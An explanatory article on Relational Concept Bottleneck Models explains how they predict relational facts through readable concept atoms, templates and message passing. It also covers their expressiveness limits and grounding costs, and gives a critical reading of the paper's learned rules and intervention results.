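# Relational Concept Bottleneck Models: interpretable prediction on relational and graph data

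## Concept bottlenecks and the problem of relational data

Relational concept bottleneck models (R-CBMs) are neural networks for predicting facts that involve several objects at once, such as whether one person is another's grandparent or which continent a country lies in. An R-CBM reaches its answer through intermediate facts that a person can read and correct. Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues presented R-CBMs in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in December 2024. R-CBMs draw on two kinds of network that had developed separately: concept bottleneck models, which researchers have used mostly to classify single images, and graph neural networks, which handle data about objects and the links between them.

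### Predicting through concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) applies two functions in sequence. The concept encoder, g, takes an input such as a photograph and returns a score for each concept on a fixed list. The task predictor, f, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the prediction for an input x is f(g(x)). *Relational Concept Based Models* (Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the R-CBM work, gives an example in which g scores a picture of a fruit from 0 to 1 on each of the concepts "red" and "round", and f uses those two scores to compute a score for "tomato". A user who doubts the answer can inspect the two concept scores.

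The name and general method come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), but the idea is older. By 2009 researchers had built systems that recognised faces and animals through attributes chosen by people, but networks that learn to go directly from pixels to answers soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn almost any such network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept's label. The method therefore requires concept labels for the training data but not for new inputs.

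They tested this by grading knee osteoarthritis from x-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and by telling apart 200 bird species in photographs through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. When they trained g and f together, the CBM did no worse than an ordinary network on the knee grades, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. It did slightly worse on the birds, misclassifying 19.9% of photographs against 17.5%.

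The bottleneck allows concept interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept score with the correct value at test time and the model recomputes its answer from the edited scores. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an x-ray is only an image artifact, she can set that score to zero and get a new grade without retraining the model. This works because the answer depends only on the concepts. In the many networks that predict concepts as a second output alongside the answer, editing a concept does not change the answer.

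Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes a value inside the model, so it shows how the model responds and is not evidence about causes in the world. In their example, swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score could still make the predicted grade more accurate, although inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis. They add that interventions make sense only if the scores track the real concepts, so they measure concept accuracy separately from prediction accuracy.

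Interest in CBMs has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 works on CBMs and found that over 80% use only images. Most assign a single label to a single input, so the question of how objects relate to one another hardly comes up.

### Entities, atoms and grounding

The slides for *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) illustrate the problem of relational data with the question of whether Bart Simpson is a US citizen. Bart's concepts are "teenager", "male" and "student", and none of them answers the question. The answer follows, at least in the example's simplified world, from the facts that Homer is a citizen and that he is Bart's parent.

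Barbiero and colleagues describe such facts using the vocabulary of first-order logic. An entity is one object in the data, here a person. A predicate is a property or a relation, such as *citizen*, which takes one entity, or *parent*, which takes two. Applying a predicate to entities or variables gives an atom. For example, parent(Homer, Bart) and parent(v₁, v₂) are both atoms, where the variables v₁ and v₂ stand for entities yet to be chosen. An atom with no variables is a ground atom, and only ground atoms can be true or false of the data.

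Grounding replaces variables with entities. For example, substituting Abe for v₁, Homer for v₂ and Bart for v₃ in the list [parent(v₁, v₂), parent(v₂, v₃)] gives [parent(Abe, Homer), parent(Homer, Bart)]. Because v₂ occurs twice, Homer must fill both places, which links the two facts into a chain from grandfather to grandson.

In this language, an ordinary CBM is a limited special case in which every predicate takes one entity. The encoder g assigns a degree of truth to ground atoms such as red(x) and round(x), and f assigns one to tomato(x), where x is always the same entity.

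### Why one entity at a time is not enough

Suppose Bart has the same features in two families, but Homer is a citizen in only one of them. A CBM that takes only Bart as input computes the same concept scores for both Barts and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of them. More training or more concepts about Bart will not help. Even adding the concept "has a citizen for a parent" would not help, because g would have to compute it from Bart's own features, which do not contain that information.

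Rock-paper-scissors, which Barbiero and colleagues used as a test problem, is a starker example. Paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. A model that receives only one player's hand can recognise it perfectly but still has no basis for predicting the outcome. The standard CBMs in their experiments scored close to chance.

A concept bottleneck model f(g(x)) could handle this game if x were a picture of both hands, with concepts such as "the left hand shows paper" and "the right hand shows rock", because there are always two players. But families and networks of documents that cite one another vary in size, so it is unclear how many entities the input should hold and which ones.

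Graph neural networks (GNNs) deal with this by letting information travel. A GNN operates on a graph that has a node for each entity and an edge for each link, and it stores a vector of numbers, h(v), for every node v. For a question about a single node, the computation has three steps:

1. **Message.** For each neighbour u of the node v, a learned function M computes a message from the two nodes' vectors. The network then combines the messages, for instance by adding them up: m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(u)).
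2. **Update.** Another learned function, U, computes the node's new vector from the old one and the combined message: h(v) becomes U(h(v), m(v)).
3. **Readout.** After some number of rounds of messages and updates, a last function R turns the vector into a prediction: y(v) = R(h(v)).

If an edge connects Homer and Bart, Bart's vector depends on Homer's after one round and can also depend on Abe's after two. The network applies the same functions M and U to every node, so the graph can gain or lose members without any change to the network. But the numbers in Bart's vector have no defined meanings. Homer's citizenship may well have influenced them, but no entry represents "Bart's parent is a citizen", so a user who knows that the network has this fact wrong has no entry to correct.

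### Enlarging the bottleneck

If GNNs handle relations but lack readable concepts, the natural move is to start from the CBM and widen its list of concepts. Barbiero and colleagues work through several ways of doing so in the 2023 text before they propose their own. They state each as a template, a pattern with variables that lists which concept atoms the task predictor may use for a given task atom. For the fruit example the template is

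tomato(v) :- red(v), round(v)

which reads: for any entity in the place of v, compute "tomato" from "red" and "round".

For a task about a pair of entities, one might list every one-place concept for v₁ and for v₂, and every two-place concept for the pair (v₁, v₂) in that order. But one can infer that Homer is Bart's father from son(Bart, Homer), and for the pair (Homer, Bart) this list contains only son(Homer, Bart). An easy fix is to include both orders, along with the pairs (v₁, v₁) and (v₂, v₂) for completeness.

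The template now includes every concept atom over the two entities in the task, but it still fails on grandparent(Abe, Bart). With *parent* as the only concept, the predictor receives four atoms: parent(Abe, Abe), parent(Abe, Bart), parent(Bart, Abe) and parent(Bart, Bart). All four are false, as they would be if Abe and Bart were unrelated. The two facts that matter, parent(Abe, Homer) and parent(Homer, Bart), both involve Homer, who is not one of the entities in the task.

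The "flat" template includes Homer by adding the concept atoms about all known entities, so whatever the answer depends on is somewhere in the list. Its first drawback is the number of inputs. With n entities, k₁ one-place concepts and k₂ two-place concepts, there are k₁n + k₂n² distinct ground atoms, and every prediction uses all of them. With one concept of each kind, that makes 12 atoms for Abe, Homer and Bart, and 1,001,000 for a thousand people.

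The flat list also loses the pattern that makes the problem easy. A grandparent is always connected to a grandchild by a chain of two parent links, whoever the person between them is. The flat template puts atoms about Homer and atoms about Marge in different input positions, so a predictor that has learned the chain through Homer has to learn it again through Marge.

When Lisa is born, the predictor has no input for her because its number of inputs is fixed. The options are to train a new model or to ignore her, and ignoring her can make answers wrong. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with the atom hasUniqueSon(Homer, Bart), which they say becomes false once parent(Homer, Lisa) is true. Lisa is a daughter, so the relation should be "only child", but with that correction the example holds. The truth of a statement about Homer and Bart can depend on a third person whom the model cannot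 represent.

Between a template that includes too few entities and one that includes them all, the R-CBM uses a template with a small, fixed number of extra variables. It tries entities in these variables and combines the results. Any entity can fill an extra variable, so Homer does not need his own place in the template.

### The gap, the claims and the versions

Barbiero and colleagues write on their slides that CBMs "cannot answer relational queries" and that relational deep learning models "do not provide concept-based explanations". They wanted one model that does both.

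This description of the gap is somewhat too broad. The results table in the 2023 text lists DeepStochLog, a neural-symbolic system (one that combines neural networks with logical rules), as both relational and interpretable, with rules known beforehand. More precisely, the field lacked a relational model with readable concepts that could learn from examples how those concepts determine the answer. Such models are still uncommon. Knab and colleagues survey many CBMs but cite only this work and one from 2025 as examples of graph structure that represents relations. They warn that such structured concept spaces can grow too large to inspect or compute with.

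In the abstract of the NeurIPS paper, Barbiero and colleagues make four claims for R-CBMs:

1. They match the performance of existing relational "black boxes", meaning networks such as GNNs whose reasoning people cannot read, on examples outside the training set.
2. They support explanations that consist of concepts and quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there exists".
3. They respond effectively when a user intervenes at test time.
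4. They withstand demanding conditions: test data unlike the training data, few training examples, and few concept labels.

Pietro Barbiero, Francesco Giannini, Gabriele Ciravegna, Michelangelo Diligenti and Giuseppe Marra share equal credit for the paper. All five co-authored the work on concept embedding models, a 2022 variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. All but Diligenti also worked on the Deep Concept Reasoner, a 2023 model that builds a logic rule for each case, and one of the R-CBMs is a relational version of it. Marra also co-authored DeepStochLog, the neural-symbolic system in the paper's comparison.

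The paper changed a good deal between versions. The August 2023 version has the templates and the step that combines results across entities, but Barbiero and colleagues say only that this step "resembles" message passing in GNNs. They test the model on seven datasets: two small games, three citation networks and two versions of a geography problem. In the October 2024 version, they rebuild the model around message passing and present both standard CBMs and message-passing GNNs as special cases of it. They also add two much larger tests, the knowledge graphs WN18RR and FB15k-237, which contain facts about English word meanings and about the world in general. The four claims appear almost word for word in both abstracts, so they predate the new theory and the large graphs.

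## How a relational bottleneck computes a prediction

Suppose a dataset contains four people, Abe, Homer, Bart and Lisa, and the question is whether Abe is Bart's grandparent. An R-CBM first scores simple facts such as parent(Abe, Homer). Then, for each person who could link Abe to Bart, it uses a template to collect the facts that might be relevant. A task predictor turns each collection into a candidate answer, and an aggregator merges the candidates into one score.

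### Scoring the atoms

Each entity comes with a vector of features, which may describe an image or come from a network trained beforehand. To encode an atom A = p(e₁, …, eₙ), the atom encoder joins the feature vectors of the n entities into one vector x and applies gₚ, a learned function specific to the predicate p. The result is the atom's embedding, a list of numbers with no individual meanings. Another learned function, s, turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1:

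h⁰(A) = gₚ(x)

y⁰(A) = s(h⁰(A))

The superscript 0 marks values computed before any atom has influenced another. gₚ receives Homer's features before Bart's for parent(Homer, Bart) and after Bart's for parent(Bart, Homer), so the two atoms can get different scores.

### Templates and hyperedges

The template for the grandparent question is

grandparent(v₁, v₂) :- parent(v₁, u), parent(u, v₂)

The variables v₁ and v₂ come from the task atom, while u is an extra variable for someone who does not appear in the task atom. The number of extra variables is the template's width, w, which is 1 here. The "tomato" template of an ordinary CBM has width 0.

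Substituting Abe for v₁ and Bart for v₂ leaves u open, so the model tries all four people as u. Each choice produces a hyperedge, a link from an ordered list of source atoms to the atom they help predict. When u is Homer, the hyperedge runs from [parent(Abe, Homer), parent(Homer, Bart)] to grandparent(Abe, Bart). The nodes of this graph are atoms rather than people, as they were in the GNN described earlier.

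All hyperedges from the same template share the same learned functions, so adding a person creates new hyperedges but no new parameters. This sharing lets R-CBMs avoid the main faults of the flat template.

The designer does not have to know exactly which atoms matter. Three variables and the single concept *parent* allow nine atoms, so a template could list all nine and let the predictor learn which two matter. The same approach on FB15k-237, which has 237 relations, would put 2,133 atoms into every grounding.

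A task can also have more than one template. Barbiero and colleagues add a second for grandparents:

grandparent(v₁, v₂) :- grandparent(v₁, u), sister(u, v₂)

If Abe is Lisa's grandparent and Lisa is Bart's sister, then Abe is Bart's grandparent. Here the source atom "Abe is Lisa's grandparent" is also a task atom, so the model has to predict it before using it to predict whether Abe is Bart's grandparent.

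### Passing messages between atoms

For this reason the model updates its atoms over T steps. In the equations below, r is a hyperedge leading to the atom A, Nᵣ(A) is the list of its source atoms, and B is any atom on that list. At each step t from 1 to T, the model computes:

1. **A new embedding from each hyperedge:** hᵣᵗ(A) = U(hᵗ⁻¹(A), [hᵗ⁻¹(B)] for B in Nᵣ(A)), where U is a learned update function.
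2. **A candidate score from each hyperedge:** yᵣᵗ(A) = f(yᵗ⁻¹(A), [hᵣᵗ(B), yᵗ⁻¹(B)] for B in Nᵣ(A)), where f is the task predictor.
3. **The atom's embedding:** hᵗ(A) = Σ hᵣᵗ(A), the sum over all hyperedges leading to A.
4. **The atom's score:** yᵗ(A) = ⊕ yᵣᵗ(A), where ⊕ is the aggregator, for which Barbiero and colleagues choose the maximum.

The final prediction is yᵀ(A). The term hᵣᵗ(B) in the equation for the candidate score looks like a mistake, because r leads to A and so produces no embedding of B. Either B's latest embedding or hᵣᵗ(A), which appears in the accompanying text, would make sense instead. The equations also need a convention for atoms that no hyperedge leads to, such as *parent* atoms in this example. These atoms keep their initial scores.

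With the sister template, the model can establish at step 1 that Abe is Lisa's grandparent and pass this on to Bart at step 2. Three of the R-CBM researchers and two colleagues later measured the effect of the number of steps in *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025). They removed facts from a geography dataset so that some questions about where a country lies required one, two or three applications of a rule. For the three-step questions, only a search three steps deep gave good results with every model they tried.

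The bottleneck is looser in the 2024 version than in the 2023 version. In 2023, Barbiero and colleagues defined f as a function of the concept scores alone. In 2024, they also gave f some embeddings and the task atom's own previous score. The initial score of grandparent(Abe, Bart) is computed directly from Abe's and Bart's features, without using any *parent* atom. Whether a particular R-CBM predicts through its concepts therefore depends on which of these inputs its task predictor uses.

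### Training

The encoder and the predictor learn together, as in the joint training that Koh and colleagues recommended for CBMs. The training data is a set of atoms Aᵢ with labels lᵢ, where 1 means true and 0 means false. If π stands for all the parameters of g, s, U and f, training looks for the π that minimises

Σ L(yᵀ(Aᵢ), lᵢ)

where L is a loss function, in these experiments cross-entropy, which grows as a score moves away from its label. The designer fixes the templates and the number of steps beforehand, and training does not alter them.

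The labelled atoms can include both concepts and tasks. Training on labels for *parent* ties its score to the ordinary meaning of the word, and training on labels for *grandparent* also adjusts the *parent* score towards whatever helps the final prediction. The 2023 version has separate concept and task losses and multiplies the task loss by a weight, λ, but its appendix describes λ as the weight of the concept loss and sets it to 0.1. The 2024 appendix repeats this although λ is no longer in the objective, so the balance between the two losses is unclear.

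### The grandparent calculation

As an invented example, suppose parent(Abe, Homer) scores 0.9, parent(Homer, Bart) scores 0.8, and every other *parent* score is 0.1. Suppose also that the task predictor takes the minimum of its two inputs.

| Person in place of u | parent(Abe, u) | parent(u, Bart) | Candidate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Homer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bart | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
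| Lisa | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Homer has the highest score of the four candidates, 0.8, so the model gives grandparent(Abe, Bart) the same score. He is the witness, the person who makes the statement true.

The answer equals a single concept score, parent(Homer, Bart). Raising parent(Lisa, Bart) to 0.7 would not change the answer, because parent(Abe, Lisa) would still limit Lisa's candidate to 0.1. In training, the error on this task atom would reach the encoder only through parent(Homer, Bart).

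### What the maximum can and cannot express

Barbiero and colleagues choose the maximum because it behaves like "there exists". When every candidate scores 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one grounding scores 1, meaning someone is both Abe's child and Bart's parent. For scores in between, the maximum is the "or" of Gödel fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth and uses the minimum as "and". An average would not behave this way. The four candidates above average 0.275, and each additional unrelated person would lower that figure further, even though Abe would still be Bart's grandfather.

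The maximum has the opposite weakness, because one wrongly high score is enough to produce a false answer. If each unrelated person independently had a 1% chance of getting such a score, the chance of at least one would be about 4% with four unrelated people and over 99.9% with a thousand.

A one-step R-CBM cannot correctly predict some statements even when every concept score is perfect. One is hasUniqueSon(Homer, Bart), the earlier example from Barbiero and colleagues, which becomes false when Lisa is born if it is read as "only child". Before her birth, the model takes the maximum over the groundings that use the people then alive. After her birth, it takes the maximum over the same groundings and new ones that include Lisa. The old groundings have not changed, and adding groundings can never lower a maximum. If the model was right before Lisa's birth, it must therefore be wrong after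 it, whatever function f computes and however many extra variables the template has.

The same argument rules out "all of Homer's children are citizens", because the birth of one non-citizen child would make it false. It also rules out every other statement that a new entity can turn from true to false.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, study GNNs with this property, meaning that a "yes" for a node remains a "yes" when the graph around the node grows. They prove that such networks can express "at least k neighbours have a given property" but not "at most k" or "all". "Exactly one" requires both "at least one" and "at most one", so these networks cannot express it either.

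An R-CBM can express "Homer has at least two children" with two extra variables, one for each child, if some concept tells the children apart. Otherwise Bart could fill both places. "At least three" needs a third extra variable, and so on. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) describes the same feature of rules in Datalog, a logical language for databases. The number of entities a rule can relate at once depends on how many variables it has, not on the size of the data.

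One way around the limit is to take the minimum over the groundings, which expresses "for every" instead of "there exists". Another is to use two steps, where the maximum first establishes whether Homer has a child other than Bart and the task predictor then negates the result. The two-step method works only if the designer thinks of the intermediate predicate and writes a template for it.

The embeddings offer a third route, because the model sums them instead of taking the maximum, as it does with the scores, and a sum can reflect how many neighbours have a property. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) describes this difference for GNNs in a setting where the network may vary with the size of the graph. Networks that aggregate by maximum match modal logic, which can express that some neighbour has a property, while those that aggregate by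 sum match graded modal logic, which can also express how many do. A multi-step R-CBM whose predictor uses embeddings could therefore detect a second child, but the count would be encoded in unlabelled numbers, where a user could neither read nor correct it.

### CBMs and GNNs as special cases

An ordinary CBM is an R-CBM with three restrictions. Every predicate takes one entity, each task has a single template that lists all the concepts of that entity, and there is only one step. No hyperedge leads to red(x) or round(x), so they keep the scores that the encoder gave them. Exactly one hyperedge leads to tomato(x), because the template has no extra variables, and the maximum of a single candidate is that candidate. If f reads only the concept scores, the prediction is

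y(tomato(x)) = f(y⁰(red(x)), y⁰(round(x)))

This is the familiar f(g(x)), with gₚ and s together in the role of the concept encoder.

For a GNN that classifies nodes, let p be the class and q the link between nodes. Barbiero and colleagues use the template p(v) :- q(v, u), so that the embedding of p(v) takes the place of the node's vector. The embeddings must not depend on the predicted scores, which is already true of the update equation above, and the model must compute a prediction only after the last step:

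yᵀ(A) = f(hᵀ(A))

Barbiero and colleagues show both cases by giving the settings that produce each model. They offer no formal theorem, and they answer "not applicable" to the question about proofs on the conference's checklist. The CBM case is straightforward, but the GNN case needs a small repair. The embedding of q(v, u) comes from the original features of v and u, and no hyperedge updates it, so information from a neighbour's neighbours cannot reach v, however many steps the model runs. Adding p(u) to the template's source atoms, which the framework allows, solves this.

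An R-CBM set up to work as a GNN predicts from the final embedding, with no named concept in between, so it provides no concept explanations. Barbiero and colleagues describe R-CBM-Emb, a version that predicts from embeddings alone, as a black box. Some other R-CBMs are interpretable.

### The cost of trying every entity

With n entities and a template of width w, each task atom has up to nʷ groundings. A grandparent question among 1,000 people has 1,000 groundings of two atoms each. A great-grandparent is one link further away, so the direct template needs two extra variables, which gives a million groundings. On WN18RR, which has 40,943 entities, a template of width 2 gives about 1.7 billion groundings for one question.

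One remedy is to write narrow templates by hand. For the Countries dataset, where the task is to find the continent on which a country lies, Barbiero and colleagues use

locIn(v₁, v₂) :- locIn(v₁, u₁), locIn(u₁, v₂), neighOf(v₁, u₂), locIn(u₂, v₂)

The first two source atoms place the country in a region and the region on the continent. The other two find a neighbouring country on the same continent. The 2023 version restricts u₁ to regions and u₂ to countries, so the model doesn't test countries such as France as regions. A designer could reduce the number of groundings further by splitting the template, because no atom contains both u₁ and u₂. Without the type restrictions, the dataset's 272 entities give 73,984 combinations for two variables. If either pair of atoms is enough to determine the answer, two templates of width 1 can replace the original with 544 groundings in total.

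The other remedy is to prune groundings that seem irrelevant. In a citation network, for example, a modeler might keep only pairs of documents where one cites the other. For WN18RR, Barbiero and colleagues kept only hyperedges whose source atoms all appear as facts in the training data. That experiment still took 14 hours and 20 minutes, while every other experiment finished within an hour.

If parent(Homer, Bart) were missing from the training data, this filter would remove the Homer hyperedge, even though the encoder scores that atom at 0.8. The filter also reduces the concept encoder's role, since every source atom is a fact that the dataset already contains.

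The experiments in *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* suggest that pruning often reduces accuracy only slightly. Trying every grounding was infeasible on WN18RR and even on Kinship, which has only 104 entities but 25 relations and 48 rules. It was feasible on Countries but generally did no better than selective methods, which the researchers attribute to the many irrelevant atoms. They also tested the Deep Concept Reasoner on WN18RR, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the correct answer always comes first. A model without rules scored 42.7, and adding rules whose source atoms were all known facts raised this to 44.2. A looser filter, which allowed one unknown atom per rule if a further rule could prove it, reached 45.6 but increased the training time from about 7 hours to 21.

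The same researchers complain that work on neural-symbolic systems often ignores the choice of groundings or relegates it to "a single sentence in the appendix". The R-CBM paper also describes its filter for WN18RR in the appendix.

R-CBMs scale poorly to very large domains, as Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim that all existing relational systems share this limitation is too broad, because a GNN sends messages only along existing links. WN18RR has about 93,000 facts, far fewer than the 1.7 billion groundings of a width-2 template. The paper also lists having to define templates as a limitation, and suggests that future versions could choose the width, select the groundings or generate the templates automatically. In the published model, whoever writes the template has to anticipate that a third person connects a grandparent to a grandchild, and training then determines how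 the facts about that person combine.

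## Explanations and interventions

The task predictor, f, combines the facts a template gathers about Abe, Bart and a possible link between them. A user of an R-CBM can always see which grounding scored highest, such as the one with Homer. The form of f determines whether the user can also see how Homer's facts led to "yes". Barbiero and colleagues compared four forms: a weighted sum, a neural network that takes concept scores as input, one that takes embeddings, and a logic rule.

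### Four ways to combine the facts

R-CBM-Linear predicts with a learned weighted sum of concept scores. Its explanation lists the concepts with the largest weights in the winning grounding. This is easy to read, but a weighted sum cannot represent rock-paper-scissors. For the task "wins", the sum adds points for the player's hand to points for the opponent's. Each hand appears once on each side across the three winning pairs (paper against rock, rock against scissors, scissors against paper), and also across the three ties. The two groups therefore have the same total score, so the winning pairs cannot all score higher than the ties.

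R-CBM-Deep replaces the sum with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a standard neural network. It can learn the game, but a user sees only the concept scores and the answer. To find out how they are connected, the user has to change a score and see how the answer responds. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, call such models locally interpretable, meaning that people can learn how the concepts affect one case, but not how the model will behave on every case.

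R-CBM-Emb applies an MLP to embeddings alone, so correcting a concept score has no effect on its answer.

The fourth version, R-DCR, builds a logic rule for each grounding and evaluates it on the concept scores. It is the main interpretable model in the paper and the only one of the four that produces rules.

### How R-DCR builds a rule

R-DCR takes its method from the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) presented in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. DCR stores two things for each concept i: a score cᵢ between 0 and 1, and an embedding. Two small neural networks read the embedding and decide how the concept enters the rule. DCR then computes the answer in five steps:

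1. **Sign.** The first network outputs φᵢ, which is near 1 if the rule should contain the concept and near 0 if it should contain its negation.
2. **Relevance.** The second network outputs ψᵢ, which is near 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and near 0 if the rule should ignore it.
3. **Match.** DCR compares the sign with the score: ℓᵢ = min(max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ)). This equals cᵢ when φᵢ is 1, and 1 − cᵢ when φᵢ is 0.
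4. **Filter.** DCR computes max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ), which is 1 for an irrelevant concept whatever its score.
5. **Conjunction.** The answer is the minimum of these values over all concepts. An irrelevant concept cannot lower it.

In the DCR paper's example, the task is to recognise a banana from the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow":

| Concept | Score cᵢ | Sign φᵢ | Relevance ψᵢ | Match ℓᵢ | After the filter |
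|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule is "banana if not round and yellow", and the minimum of the last column gives an answer of 1.

By default, the relevance network gives preference in the rule to concepts that score above the average for that case, and a designer can adjust the threshold to get longer or shorter rules. R-DCR compares the atoms within one hyperedge, so the Homer grounding and the Lisa grounding each get their own rule. The aggregator then takes the maximum, which is the "or" of the same fuzzy logic.

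The answer follows exactly from the rule and the scores, so a user can check that step by hand. Neural networks choose the rule from unlabelled numbers, and the rule can change from one case to the next. In the DCR paper, Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the model's global behaviour "may not be directly interpretable". To approximate it, they collect the rules from many cases, round their values to true or false, and join the rules with "or". When they did this for adding two handwritten digits, every rule was correct except one, which gave 8 as the sum of 3 and 6. That rule appeared once, while the others each appeared about 70 to 140 times, so it was easy to spot as an anomaly.

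### Where "there exists" belongs

Barbiero and colleagues translate an R-CBM with a rule-based predictor into a formula of this form, where v stands for the entities in the task and u for the extra ones:

∀v ∃u body(v, u) → task(v)

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there exists", and the body is the condition that the rule places on the concepts. The formula is correct only if "there exists u" applies to the body alone:

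∀v ((∃u body(v, u)) → task(v))

In the family example, this means that if anyone is both Abe's child and Bart's parent, then Abe is Bart's grandparent. Applying "there exists u" to the whole implication gives a much weaker statement, which requires the implication to hold for at least one person. In logic, an implication with a false condition counts as true. Lisa is not Bart's parent, so the implication holds for her even if grandparent(Abe, Bart) is false. The weaker statement is true whenever at least one person is not both Abe's child and Bart's parent, which is nearly always.

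The notation in both versions of the paper suggests this weaker reading. In 2023, Barbiero and colleagues put the existential quantifier and a colon before the whole implication, and the learned rules in the 2024 version have a similar form. Their explanation in words and the computation are both correct.

The "for every v" at the start of a printed rule is harder to justify, because it generalises from one case and R-DCR can build different rules for different cases. The model may not use the same rule for one family as for another, so someone has to check how often the generalisation holds.

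### What the learned rules contain

Barbiero and colleagues print eight examples of rules and describe R-DCR's rules as "semantically meaningful". For rock-paper-scissors they give one rule each for winning, losing and tying:

- v wins if v shows paper and u shows rock.
- v loses if v shows scissors and u shows rock.
- v ties if v shows rock and u shows rock.

The full rules also include which hands each player is not showing. All three rules are correct if u can only be the opponent. If u could be v, every player showing rock would satisfy the rule for a tie. Each rule covers one of the nine possible pairs of hands, so describing the whole game would take six more.

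In the Tower of Hanoi dataset, a disk is well positioned if the disk below it, if any, is larger and the disk above it, if any, is smaller. The atom top(a, b) means that disk a lies directly on disk b. The first printed rule is

correct(v) ← top(u₁, v) ∧ top(v, u₂) ∧ larger(v, u₁) ∧ larger(u₂, v) ∧ larger(u₂, u₁)

This describes a disk with a smaller one above it and a larger one below it, which matches the definition. The last atom is redundant because it follows from the two before it. The rule does not apply to the top or bottom disk of a tower because each lacks one of the two neighbours.

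The second printed rule is

correct(v) ← top(v, u₂) ∧ top(u₁, u₂) ∧ top(u₂, u₁) ∧ larger(v, u₂) ∧ larger(u₂, v)

No tower can satisfy this rule, because disk u₁ would have to lie directly on u₂ while u₂ lay directly on u₁, and v would have to be both larger and smaller than u₂. The researchers left out negated atoms for brevity, but restoring them would only add conditions, so there would still be no tower that satisfies the rule.

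The rule may be a printing error, or it may reflect what the model did on some input. R-DCR scores top(u₁, u₂) and top(u₂, u₁) separately, and nothing in the model prevents both scores from being high. If the concept encoder scored both high, the rule could produce a high score for an arrangement that cannot exist. A user could then treat the rule as a sign that something was wrong, but not as a meaningful rule about towers. The DCR paper reports how often each rule occurred for the digits. Without such counts for R-DCR, a reader cannot tell whether the impossible rule was rare.

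The rules for the citation networks are simple. In Cora, a dataset of machine learning papers, a document is about neural networks if it cites a document that is about neural networks and not about five other listed topics. If each document has only one topic, the five negations add nothing, and the rule amounts to "a document has the same topic as one it cites". Barbiero and colleagues count this as discovering a meaningful rule when the correct rules are unknown. But they wrote almost the same rule by hand for the neural-symbolic system DeepStochLog. In the 2023 version, the citation condition also appears in square brackets after the rest of the rule, which suggests that it came from the choice of groundings and was not learned by R-DCR.

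Taken literally, the Cora rule requires only one citation. A document that cites one paper on neural networks and nine on genetic algorithms satisfies the rule for neural networks, and probably a similar rule for genetic algorithms. The model then chooses between the two based on small differences in their scores, which are not part of the rule.

The Countries rule is better evidence of learning. According to this rule, a country lies on a continent if it lies in some region and that region lies on the continent. R-DCR had four atoms available in the template, including two about a neighbouring country, and the printed rule keeps only the two that determine the continent.

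### Correcting concepts and rules

To test interventions, Barbiero and colleagues added strong random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 20, to the input features of rock-paper-scissors and Tower of Hanoi, which made the encoders mispredict about half of the concepts. The researchers then measured each model's ROC-AUC before and after correcting these concepts. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 means the model ranks every true case above every false one.

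| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, before | After | Hanoi, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CBM-Linear | 49.46 | 47.83 | 49.26 | 100.00 |
| R-CBM-Deep | 51.35 | 82.02 | 50.07 | 100.00 |
| R-DCR | 54.47 | 100.00 | 49.48 | 100.00 |
| CBM-Linear | 49.41 | 47.75 | 50.01 | 55.03 |
| CBM-Deep | 50.83 | 47.78 | 50.44 | 60.14 |
| DCR | 51.22 | 49.07 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

The Hanoi results support relational concepts. When given correct concepts, all three R-CBMs went from chance to a perfect score, while the standard models ended between 50 and 60 because correct facts about one disk do not determine whether it is well positioned. On rock-paper-scissors, R-CBM-Linear did not benefit from correct concepts, as expected for a model that uses a weighted sum.

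R-DCR's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because R-DCR received corrections to its rules as well as its concepts. It needed both because the noise changes the embeddings as well as the scores, and R-DCR's networks use the embeddings to choose the rule, so correcting only the scores can leave a wrong rule in place. But the right facts and the right rule together determine the answer, whatever the model learned. Barbiero and colleagues do not report how R-DCR did with concept corrections alone or explain how they corrected the rules.

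R-CBM-Deep's score of 82.02 is puzzling. Its predictor reads only concept scores and was perfect on rock-paper-scissors without noise, so correcting every concept should have restored a result close to 100. Perhaps the interventions corrected only some of the concept scores. Or the predictor may have learned to use small differences between concept scores, which disappear when the scores are set to exactly zero or one.

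The corrections were simulated. According to the conference checklist, the research involved no human subjects, so the experiment does not show whether people can find the wrong concepts or how long it takes them. Even a three-disk tower has 12 concept scores, one for each combination of two relations and six ordered pairs of disks. Taking the maximum over groundings also makes some corrections harder than others. A user can change a wrong "no" to "yes" by correcting the facts about one witness, but changing a wrong "yes" to "no" requires correcting every grounding that produces a high score, and a large domain may have many.

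### What lies behind a concept

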